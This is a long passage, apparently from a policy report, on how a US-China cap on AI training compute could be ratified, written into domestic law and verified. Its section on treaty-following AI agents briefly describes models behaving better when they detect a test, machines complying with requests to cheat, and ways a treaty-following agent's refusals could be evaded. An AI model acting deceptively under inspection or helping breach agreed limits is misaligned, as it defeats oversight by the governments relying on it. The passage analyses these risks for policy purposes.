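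A court might never rule on any of this, so the political risk is greater than the legal one. When approving earlier arms treaties, the Senate declared more than once that it expected militarily significant limits to be submitted as treaties. Opponents of a cap could also point out that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, the Chinese government would regard any agreement to limit its AI capabilities as a form of arms control. A president who signed alone would give the next one a respectable reason to call the agreement unlawful and drop it. Submitting the agreement as a treaty or having Congress approve it by statute avoids this problem.

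### Ratification in China and the European Union

Under a 1990 Chinese law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify several kinds of treaty, including political treaties, treaties that conflict with existing Chinese law, and any treaty whose parties have agreed that it must be ratified. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve most other agreements itself. A clause requiring ratification of the example cap would therefore be enough to bring it before the Standing Committee. The committee meets about every two months and is very unlikely to reject something the leadership wants.

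China could thus ratify within weeks, but it may choose not to. Its government sent the nuclear test ban treaty to the legislature more than twenty years ago, and the legislature has not ratified it. Outsiders generally assume that Beijing is waiting for the United States to ratify first. A foreign government would also learn less from the Chinese legislature's vote than from a contested vote in the US Senate, because the Chinese vote follows the leadership's decision.

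In China, getting approval from the ministries may be harder than the ratification that follows. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in 2026, lists the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the security services and the army among the bodies with a stake in AI policy. None of them is clearly in charge of judging the risks of frontier models. In the United States, several agencies are competing for that role. The roadmap forecasts that dialogue between the two countries will take at least one to two years and end in something other than a single arms control treaty.

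In the European Union, the Commission proposes an agreement, the member governments meeting in the Council authorize its signature, the European Parliament usually has to consent, and the Council then takes the final decision. The EU took 617 days after signing to ratify the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organization of 46 states. That was ten weeks longer than the whole interim period of the example cap, even though the convention asked little of the EU beyond its own AI Act. The EU signed on 5 September 2024, and the annexes to the proposal to ratify are dated 3 June 2025 (European Commission, *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026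 (Council of Europe, 2026).

A cap on training could take even longer to ratify. EU law leaves national security to the member states, so an agreement that covered military models would probably need ratification by each of them as well as by the EU. The EU's trade agreement with Canada, signed in 2016, also needs both, and several national parliaments had still not approved it in 2025.

### Bargaining with a rival and a legislature

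In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A negotiator bargains both with a foreign counterpart and with people at home, such as legislators, ministries and industries. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the set of deals that would win approval at home. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

The choice between a statute and a treaty can determine whether a deal is possible. Suppose the Chinese leadership would accept any common cap up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, because a higher one would let the United States make use of its larger stock of chips. Suppose also that a bill could pass both houses of Congress with a cap of 8 × 10^25 or more, but a treaty could win two-thirds of the Senate only with a cap of at least 3 × 10^26. Both countries could then accept a cap of 10^26 if the president used a statute,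 but no cap would work for a treaty, because the Senate's minimum would be above Beijing's maximum.

A small win-set can also help a negotiator. An American who says that the Senate would never accept a limit below 3 × 10^26 is easy to believe, and Beijing may give way. A similar claim from a Chinese negotiator would be harder to check. Chatham House, a London think tank, thinks China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that is a fixed limit and how much is a bargaining position.

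Putnam distinguished between a government that chooses to break its word and one that cannot get the deal approved, which he called involuntary defection. The other country often can't tell which has happened. If the example cap failed in the Senate in 2028, some officials in Beijing would conclude that the president had never meant to deliver it and had only wanted to slow Chinese developers.

An agreement would face plenty of domestic opposition. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, advises its government to talk but sign nothing. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that outsiders cannot tell a compliant AI programme from one that breaks the rules, so a limit would hold back only the side that honoured it. Chatham House points to the companies, which have commercial reasons to resist limits on capability and know far more about their own models than any regulator.

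Leaders can win support for a treaty by promising spending. To get the Senate's approval of New START in December 2010, eight months after he signed it, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. An AI cap might need a similar promise, perhaps of public money for data centres that run existing models. But a concession that wins support in one country can lose it in the other. If the Senate made its approval conditional on inspectors being able to enter any Chinese data centre at a day's notice, the president would have to renegotiate with Beijing, and the deal could fail the way START II did. Showing a draft to a few sceptical senators before signature is much less disruptive than discovering their conditions a year afterwards.

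### What has to happen before a treaty binds anyone

The simplest condition for entry into force is a number of ratifications, such as the 60 that the Law of the Sea convention needed. This prevents any one state from blocking the treaty, but every state's ratification counts equally. Sixty countries with no large data centres could bring an AI treaty into force without affecting any frontier developer.

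Drafters can instead name the states that must ratify. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states, and it entered into force 20 months after it opened for signature. Naming states worked well there because all three named governments wanted the treaty, while the test ban treaty's much longer list included governments that did not want that treaty.

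A third kind of condition requires ratification by states responsible for a given share of the activity the treaty regulates. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, less than 16 months after signature. States joining such a treaty know that most of their competitors will face the same limits.

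#### Kyoto and Paris

Both of the main climate agreements could enter into force only after ratification by countries that produced a set share of emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set binding emission targets for industrialized countries. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications, including those of industrialized countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

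The United States had produced 36.1 per cent of the emissions. Five months before Kyoto, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries without new commitments for developing ones. The Clinton administration signed in 1998 anyway but never sent the protocol to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The remaining countries had 63.9 per cent of the emissions and the protocol needed 55 per cent, so any country with more than 8.9 per cent could block it. Russia had 17.4 per cent. It ratified in November 2004, six months after the EU had agreed terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005. Russia gave up little by ratifying, since its emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy and were far below its target.

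The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, could enter into force only after at least 55 parties, together accounting for at least 55 per cent of world emissions, had joined. The United States and China, which together accounted for about 38 per cent, joined on the same day in September 2016. The agreement entered into force on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption.

Paris was faster mainly because it demanded less. Each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. At the last moment, American officials insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' emission cuts, because a binding target might have required a vote in the Senate. Obama could then join on his own authority, but his successor could also withdraw without the Senate. Countries could not give notice of withdrawal during the agreement's first three years, and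 a withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017, but the United States did not leave until November 2020. Biden rejoined three months later. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, when the three-year restriction no longer applied, and the country left in January 2026.

A slow procedure is useful only if the time is spent winning lasting support, and waiting for one reluctant country wins very little of it. Kyoto took seven years to enter into force and still was not especially durable. It never bound the United States, and Canada withdrew when it was going to miss its target. Speed did reduce the durability of the American promise under Paris, where the features that let a president join in months also let the next one leave.

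The climate agreements could also survive an American exit, and no other country followed when the United States first left the Paris Agreement in 2020. A cap between two AI powers would end as soon as one of them left, so durability matters more and speed matters less than they did for the Paris Agreement.

### The Council of Europe convention on AI

The only binding international AI treaty opened for signature worldwide is still not in force. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from the Council's member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

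Sixteen countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention by its first anniversary, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. Four more countries signed over the next nine months, the last being Albania, which became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page, in a copy from 23 October 2026, still lists only one ratification, the EU's. No other had come to light by late November.

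The EU's ratification counts toward the five required, but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Its 27 member states are, but none of them has signed separately. Of the other 19 Council members, 15 have signed and none has ratified. If four more states ratified in December 2026, three of them Council members, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, almost 31 months after it opened for signature.

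Each ratification counts equally, whatever the size of the state. Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino have all signed, and their three ratifications would satisfy the requirement for member states. This is reasonable for a human rights treaty, because a state's compliance is useful whatever its neighbours do. A training limit with the same condition could enter into force without binding either the United States or China.

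Most signatories still have domestic steps to complete before they can ratify. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister said that a legal analysis and changes to national law would come before ratification, the news site Meta.mk reported.

The United States signed on the first day, under Biden, but has not ratified. The Dutch Treaty Database shows no withdrawal of the American signature, so the interim obligation probably still applies. Ratification looks unlikely under Trump, who has rejected global regulation of AI.

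American ratification would do little to limit training. The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they, or companies acting for them, use AI. They must assess risks, provide oversight and give people a way to complain. Each state must also address the risks from other private companies' use of AI, but may choose whether to apply the convention's rules to them or take different measures. The EU declared that it would apply the rules through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

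The exclusions matter more for a frontier developer. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a model with 10^27 FLOP and keep it in the laboratory without the convention applying. The provision closest to a prohibition is a duty to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban. This duty does not extend to training, and a state can comply by deciding that no ban is necessary.

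Adding a cap to the convention later would also be inconvenient. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, and any party can leave on about three months' notice. China took no part in the drafting, so it could join only after entry into force and with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. The preamble mentions that further agreements may supplement the convention, but states can negotiate a separate treaty without relying on it.

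### A condition for the example cap

Suppose the two states in the example are the United States and China. Their treaty could provide that it enters into force on 1 July 2028 if both have ratified it and exchanged ratification documents by then, or 30 days after the exchange if that happens later. If they have not exchanged them by 31 December 2028, the treaty would lapse unless both agree in writing to extend the deadline.

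Requiring ratification by the United States and China by name is better than requiring ratification by states with a given share of the world's computing capacity. Suppose the United States has 70 per cent of the capacity for training frontier models, China has 15 per cent and all other countries have 15 per cent. Under the Paris Agreement's threshold of 55 per cent, the United States alone could bring the treaty into force and would then be the only state bound by it. To make China's ratification necessary, the threshold would have to be above 85 per cent, because the United States and the other countries together have that much. But the United States and China together also have 85 per cent, so they would need at least one more country, which could hold out for concessions as Russia did over Kyoto. The parties would also have to agree on how much capacity each has, and governments know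 far less about one another's chips than they knew about emissions in 1990.

The drawback of naming only two states is that the treaty would not at first bind developers elsewhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States and China halted without enforcement against third countries, the next-closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. This rough guess suggests that the two states could start alone and recruit others once the cap is in force. The paper's draft agreement, which prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP (a hundredth of the example cap), also begins with the United States and China and lets other states join later. Waiting for other states to ratify would give developers everywhere, including in the United States and China, more time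 to train.

If the two governments exchange ratification documents at the same time, neither has to ratify first and wait for the other. China could complete its procedure in 2027 and hold its document until the American one was ready. The fixed date helps developers and regulators plan, and it stops either government from bringing the cap forward to catch a rival in the middle of a training run.

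The final deadline will be the most disputed part, because a Senate minority could kill the treaty without voting it down, by delaying the bill until the end of 2028. But without a deadline, opponents of START II and the test ban delayed for years, and the governments that had kept their side had no agreed point at which they could stop complying. The proposed date falls between the presidential election of November 2028 and the next president's inauguration, so the outgoing president would have a last chance to finish, and the new one would not inherit an old signature of uncertain value. If the treaty lapsed, both states would be free on the same day, so neither would keep holding back its developers after the other had given up on the cap.

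## Writing the limits into domestic law before they bind

To enforce the example cap, the United States and China would each need legal power over their own developers, which they can establish before the treaty takes effect. They can also build domestic entrenchment, meaning laws, agencies, budgets and interests that make a promise hard to reverse. Unlike audience costs, entrenchment can restrain a government even if the public never hears of a breach. For example, a president who wanted to allow a secret training run would still have to get past a licensing office and its lawyers.

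### What a government can put in place early

The basic step is to pass an implementing statute, which turns a treaty's obligations into domestic rules for companies and officials. Congress could pass one in 2027 that made training above 10^26 FLOP unlawful from 1 July 2028. A fixed date prevents a president from blocking the ban by doing nothing, which would be possible if the ban started only when the president certified that China had a matching rule. Congress could add that the ban ends if the treaty lapses, so that American developers would not stay under a cap that China had never ratified.

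Other measures can take effect before the ban. A new agency could hire engineers and write technical rules. Owners of advanced chips could register the number and location of their chips. Developers could apply for a licence before any run above, say, 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the cap, so the agency would know in 2027 which developers were preparing which runs. Congress is already considering a limited form of chip tracking. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers want to attach several chip bills to the annual defence bill, including the Chip Security Act, which aims to reveal where exported chips end up. A cap on American developers would also need a register of chips in the United States.

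Penalties have to be large to matter. If a chip rents for $2 an hour (an assumed price), the 29-day run on 100,000 chips costs about $139 million. New York's new law on frontier developers allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even a $3 million fine would add only about 2 per cent to the cost of breaking the cap.

Congress could let private parties sue to enforce the limits. Federal courts hear a suit only from someone with a concrete injury, so a worried citizen would probably not qualify, but a licensed developer that lost customers to a rival's illegal model might. Congress could also copy the False Claims Act, under which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of any money recovered. None of this would help much against a training run that the government ordered, because the government could refuse to produce the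 evidence on national security grounds.

The table ranks the six measures by a rough judgement of how hard they would be to undo in the United States, hardest first.

| Measure | How a government could undo it | Who would defend it |
|---|---|---|
| Right of third parties to sue | Congress repeals it | Judges, competitors, whistleblowers |
| Cap in a statute | Congress repeals it, or the president does not enforce it | The law's sponsors, developers that planned around it |
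| Penalties | The president pardons offenders or settles cases cheaply | Prosecutors, developers that complied |
| Chip register | The agency stops updating it, but cannot recall data it has shared | Companies that sell tracking equipment, the other state |
| Licences for large runs | The agency grants them freely | Licence holders, agency engineers |
| Agency and its budget | The president dismisses staff, or Congress cuts the money | Staff, contractors, members of Congress with offices in their districts |

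The agency comes last because a president can badly damage one without changing the law. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled most of the US Agency for International Development within months, without a vote by Congress to abolish it. Licensing is only a little safer. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

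However, the stronger measures depend on the weaker ones. A competitor with a right to sue cannot prove much if no agency has measured the training run. Most of the defenders in the table will not yet exist when the agreement is signed, while the cap's likely opponents, the largest developers and chip sellers, already have lobbyists. A government that waits until early 2028 to pass the statute gives the cap's supporters almost no time to organize.

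### Exemptions in the American law on chemical weapons

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and the treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997. Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, 540 days after entry into force, which is almost as long as the whole interim period in the example. Until then the government could not make chemical companies declare what they produced, as the treaty required. In *Still Rudderless*, Smithson blamed the delay on neglect and political games in Congress and the White House. Federal agencies then argued over who would do what until President Clinton settled the matter in June 1999. By then Italy, China, France and Germany had threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until the American declaration arrived.

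The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 also took back part of what the United States had promised. The treaty allows challenge inspections, in which a state that suspects another of cheating can have inspectors sent to any site at short notice. The idea was originally American, and in 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush proposed that no state should have a right to refuse. But the 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. It also bars inspectors from taking chemical samples out of the country for analysis, and limits what companies must report about low concentrations of some chemicals.

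The Congressional Research Service (2002) explained that these provisions were meant to protect national security and companies' trade secrets. Supporters of the treaty thought that a refusal would violate one of its basic premises, and that other countries might copy the exemptions. They backed the bill anyway, hoping to improve it later. But congressional leaders folded it unchanged into a large spending bill, so the House and Senate never held the negotiations where supporters could have raised their objections.

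While Congress was still considering exemptions, Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* warned that other governments would use them to turn away inspectors requested by the United States. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so their response to an American refusal is untested. The exemptions may have contributed to the lack of requests, because a state has less reason to ask if it expects a refusal or expects the target to demand the same right to refuse.

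An AI statute could weaken the example cap in the same ways. Congress might let the president close military data centres to inspectors, or it might forbid inspectors to take computer logs abroad. Suppose inspectors would catch 80 per cent of illegal runs at ordinary sites and none at exempt sites, which hold a tenth of the country's chips. A government planning to cheat would use the exempt sites, where inspectors would catch nothing, so the average detection rate of 72 per cent across all chips would be misleading.

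The 1998 law also gives strong protection to the companies that inspectors visit. A company can sue the US government for compensation if an inspector takes or reveals its confidential information. Once the company has made a basic case, the government has to disprove it. If the government has to pay, it must impose sanctions lasting at least ten years on the responsible inspector. Some protection is reasonable, and it probably made the treaty easier for the industry to accept. But the law gives no similar right to someone who wants the treaty enforced. If an AI statute copied this approach, nobody outside the government could sue over an illegal training run, even though developers could sue over an intrusive inspection.

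Negotiators can reduce this risk by exchanging draft implementing laws before ratification. If Beijing saw an exemption for military data centres in an American draft, it could withhold its own ratification until Congress removed the exemption.

### Europe's postponement of the AI Act

Even a law with a fixed starting date can change before it applies. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most of these systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover.

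In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, urged the European Commission to delay parts of the AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but on 19 November the Commission proposed one, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and the member governments approved it in just over eight months, less than half the interim period in the example.

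The official reason for the delay was that technical standards, the bodies that certify products and the national authorities were behind schedule, according to *EU Omnibus Delay Reshapes Regulatory Compliance Timeline*, an article by AI CERTS, a company that sells AI certifications. Consumer groups objected that the delay could weaken protection in sensitive areas. The delay also permanently exempts more systems, because most systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless someone significantly changes their design.

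The companies wanted relief from the rules, and they could argue for it by pointing out that the standards were unfinished, without having to win an argument about the rules' merits. A government could therefore assess whether its partner will postpone an AI cap by checking, six months before the cap takes effect, whether the partner's agency has published its technical rules and filled its posts.

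*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) cautions against treating the Omnibus as a general pause. The Omnibus added bans, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It also left in place the separate duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce serious risks but face no limit on the size of a training run.

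The postponement also affected the EU's declaration, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, that it would use the AI Act to apply the Council of Europe's AI convention to private companies. The EU postponed a large part of the Act ten weeks later. This broke no treaty, because the convention was not yet in force, but the EU was already rewriting the Act when it made this promise to the other signatories.

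### American state laws and federal attempts to override them

Some of the most detailed American rules on frontier AI are state laws, and several have yet to take effect. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. Neither law caps training, but both test whether a law can survive until its starting date while a stronger government tries to remove it.

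Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it once, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued, but no court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

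In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would require developers training models above 10^26 operations to have safety plans and report incidents, and would let whistleblowers sue. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

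The federal government has had less success in removing state laws. Only a valid federal law or regulation can override, or "preempt", them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority.

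Congress has also been drafting bills. In June, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Less than two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing such a measure. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia argued on a panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that companies need one national standard and that conflicting state rules hurt small businesses most.

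The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The example cap happens to use the same figure. The bill's original text would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any rule more protective than the federal one. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the change.

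State officials have evidently defended their laws better than consumer groups defended the AI Act's timetable. They have votes in their own legislatures and allies in both parties in Washington. But a federal government can get much of what it wants by threatening lawsuits or writing a letter, so a foreign government would be rash to rely on state law alone. For the example cap, Congress could set a national ceiling and let states enforce it or adopt a lower one. If a later president stopped enforcing the ceiling, state attorneys general could still enforce it, and the president cannot dismiss them.

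The elections of November 2026 made such a law somewhat more likely but did not remove the obstacles. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so they need four Republicans to end debate on most bills. They also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. The same obstacles would make a cap hard to repeal once Congress had passed it.

### The White House Accord

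Companies can make promises much faster than legislatures can pass laws. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump called "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge.

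By early December the companies had agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the end of January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If they meet the first deadline, outside auditors will be in place about three months after the signing. By comparison, the United States took more than two years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force just to decide which agencies would carry it out.

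The Accord contains no limit on training. It also does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor. A company can leave without breaking any law. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company for misleading the public about what it does, and a public promise of audits might give it grounds, but the president who sponsored the Accord appoints the commissioners.

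According to the Accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Providing a basis for such legislation is probably the Accord's main use for a future treaty. By July 2028 the auditors would have eighteen months of experience inside the laboratories, and an implementing statute could give them a legal right to stay. Beijing would have little reason to count the Accord itself as an American commitment.

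### Whether Chinese law can reassure outsiders

In China, the leadership controls the legislature and the courts, so a statute does little to constrain it. In 2018, the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the constitutional limit of two presidential terms, as Xi Jinping wanted. A cap on training would be much easier to repeal. Simmons's finding about currency promises and the rule of law also gives little reason for confidence in China's commitments.

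China can implement a treaty quickly when its leaders want to. It issued regulations on its chemical industry in December 1995, sixteen months before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, whereas the United States did not pass its implementing law until eighteen months after. But this is little evidence of what would happen if China's leaders changed their minds, since the State Council could have withdrawn the regulations as easily as it issued them.

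Defenders of a deal with China can also argue that American limits are less entrenched than they look, unless those limits are set by statute. A president can revoke executive orders and withdraw from most treaties without asking Congress, but cannot repeal a statute.

Steps that would be expensive or slow to reverse, whoever was in charge, would give outsiders better evidence of China's commitment than Chinese law. If China sealed 100,000 chips from signature until July 2028, it would give up computing time worth about $2.6 billion at $2 per chip-hour, a sunk cost in Fearon's terms. Sealing the chips would also leave China's developers with fewer for a rush before the deadline, provided the other side could confirm that the seals were intact.

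The two governments may therefore need different assurances. China could reasonably insist on an American statute. The United States would gain more from early inspections or sealed chips in China than from a law passed by the Standing Committee. It would be hard to compare the value of the two steps, and each side would probably claim that it was giving up more.

### AI agents that refuse to breach a treaty

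A more speculative idea is to build the restraint into the tools a government uses. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy AI agents that generally obey orders but refuse to do anything that would breach a particular treaty. An agent here is an AI system that can carry out a long task by itself, using software as a person would. The paper extends an earlier proposal by O'Keefe and others for agents that follow domestic law.

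In the paper's simplest version, the agent reasons in writing before it accepts a goal or takes a step. It looks for anything in the task that might conflict with the treaty, finds the relevant provision and considers the plausible readings. If the text is unclear, it may consult other rules of international law or rulings by a tribunal the parties have set up. It then judges the chance of a breach and refuses if that exceeds the level of risk the parties have accepted. Such an agent should decline a request in August 2028 to prepare a 10^27 FLOP run, and perhaps suggest a smaller one.

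The paper also argues that ordinary AI agents will make treaties harder to keep. A government that wants to cheat today needs people's help, and some may refuse or tell a journalist. An agent that is loyal to the government but indifferent to law has no career to protect and no fear of prison. The paper cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. If governments replace officials with such agents, they will remove one of the oldest domestic checks on secret breaches. Treaty-following agents might restore part of it.

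#### What the agents could bind

The proposal covers only agents that states deploy. Private companies do most frontier training, so the proposal would not cover the runs that the example cap mainly concerns unless domestic law required developers to use such agents too. A government could also avoid using the agents by having human engineers start the run. This loophole will shrink if AI systems come to do most model development, because engineers working without them would then be slow.

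A determined official could also split the training among several agents. If three agents each trained the same model in turn for 5 × 10^25 FLOP, each stage would use half the cap of 10^26 FLOP, but the total would be 1.5 × 10^26. An agent that saw only its own stage would have no reason to refuse.

The treaty would not forbid a run above the cap until July 2028, so a faithful agent would carry out such a run before then. The two governments would have to give their agents a different text for the interim, such as a standstill agreement. That would not be difficult, since an agent can follow a text whether or not it is legally in force.

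#### Whether the agents would be reliable

AI systems have become fairly good at international law. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading contest for law students, and the judges gave them average to superior marks, praising their organization and clarity but finding the legal analysis weak. In another experiment, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct way to identify a rule of customary law but had not used it to reach their answers. Written reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how an agent decided. Some models also behave better when they recognize a test, so an agent could pass an inspection and still help with a breach later.

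Small failure rates matter because a government can repeat a request many times. If an agent refuses a forbidden request 99 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A government that varied the wording would probably succeed sooner.

#### Who would check them

Each state would need to know that the other's agents had the agreed design and kept it. The paper suggests that the parties publish their agents' instructions, but acknowledges that someone would still have to confirm that the deployed agents use them. A government could show visitors a compliant agent and run a different one elsewhere. It could also retrain its agents, which would take far less time than repealing a statute.

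A thorough check would mean letting a rival examine the systems that handle a state's military planning and intelligence. One of the main hoped-for benefits of treaty-following agents in the paper is less need for intrusive inspections, but in this case inspectors would examine these systems instead of data centres, and the systems are even more secret.

The idea is more practical for a narrow task that both sides could examine. For example, an agent that schedules work in a registered data centre could refuse any job that would take a model's total compute above 10^26 FLOP. But that mostly requires an accurate count of operations, which ordinary software could keep without interpreting a treaty.

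## Setting up verification before the limits apply

A rival government does not know how many operations a developer has used in a training run, and it has little reason to accept the developer's own figure. Under the example cap, the United States and China would have eighteen months to set up ways of checking each other. That is long enough to register chips and train inspectors, but probably too short to build monitoring into the chips themselves.

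### What inspectors have to establish

Each state needs to find out where the other's AI chips are, what they are computing and whether the other has undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the problem into checking that a state's declared uses of its chips are what it claims and detecting undeclared uses, either inside a known data centre or at a hidden one. It covers only activities that take thousands of chips for several months, which excludes most universities and small companies but includes a run near the cap.

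Inspectors cannot watch every operation, so many proposals rely on compute accounting. The operator of a data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips have run, and inspectors confirm as many as they can. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip time is too short for an illegal run. A site with 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, can carry out about 6.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, or 6.3 times the cap. Inspectors must therefore account for at least 84 per cent of the site's chip time to rule out a run above the cap.

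The task is harder for a whole country, because a developer can spread one run across several data centres. A million chips could carry out 126 times the cap in a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the chips' use to rule out a breach. They are unlikely to manage that by checking registers alone. They would also need a way to stop separate groups of chips from working on the same model.

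### Locating and counting the chips

Each government first makes a baseline declaration that lists its data centres, the AI chips in each, and the largest models its developers have trained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that governments could set up a register of chip owners and locations in less than a year. The declaration would help the other side choose targets in a war and show which companies were expanding. But satellites can find the largest data centres anyway, so a government reveals less by listing those.

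Each side can compare the other's declaration with sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organization Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole, without naming the companies that own them. Public records would therefore probably help Beijing check an American declaration more than they would help Washington check a Chinese one.

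New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies make them. Fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it through packaging and shipping until another inspector checks it in at a data centre. This would show each government which chips the other's developers had ordered.

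Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking would be technically sufficient for new chips, but they set aside legal and diplomatic problems. One serious problem is that Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and would not accept it as a party to the treaty, yet the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips. China would also have to admit inspectors to its own chip factories, which it is building partly to escape American control.

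Inspectors then visit the declared sites, check serial numbers and count the chips. This needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart thought it could begin within a year. To make sure the chips aren't moved between visits, the two states could install cameras and watch the entrances, as American and Soviet inspectors did at each other's missile plants from 1988. Monitored entrances could take almost two years to set up, so the two governments would need to start work on them when they sign the agreement. Inspectors would learn about a data centre's layout, cooling and networking, which have commercial value. They would not need to see any code, so they could not determine what the chips are computing by counting them.

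### Checking what the chips compute

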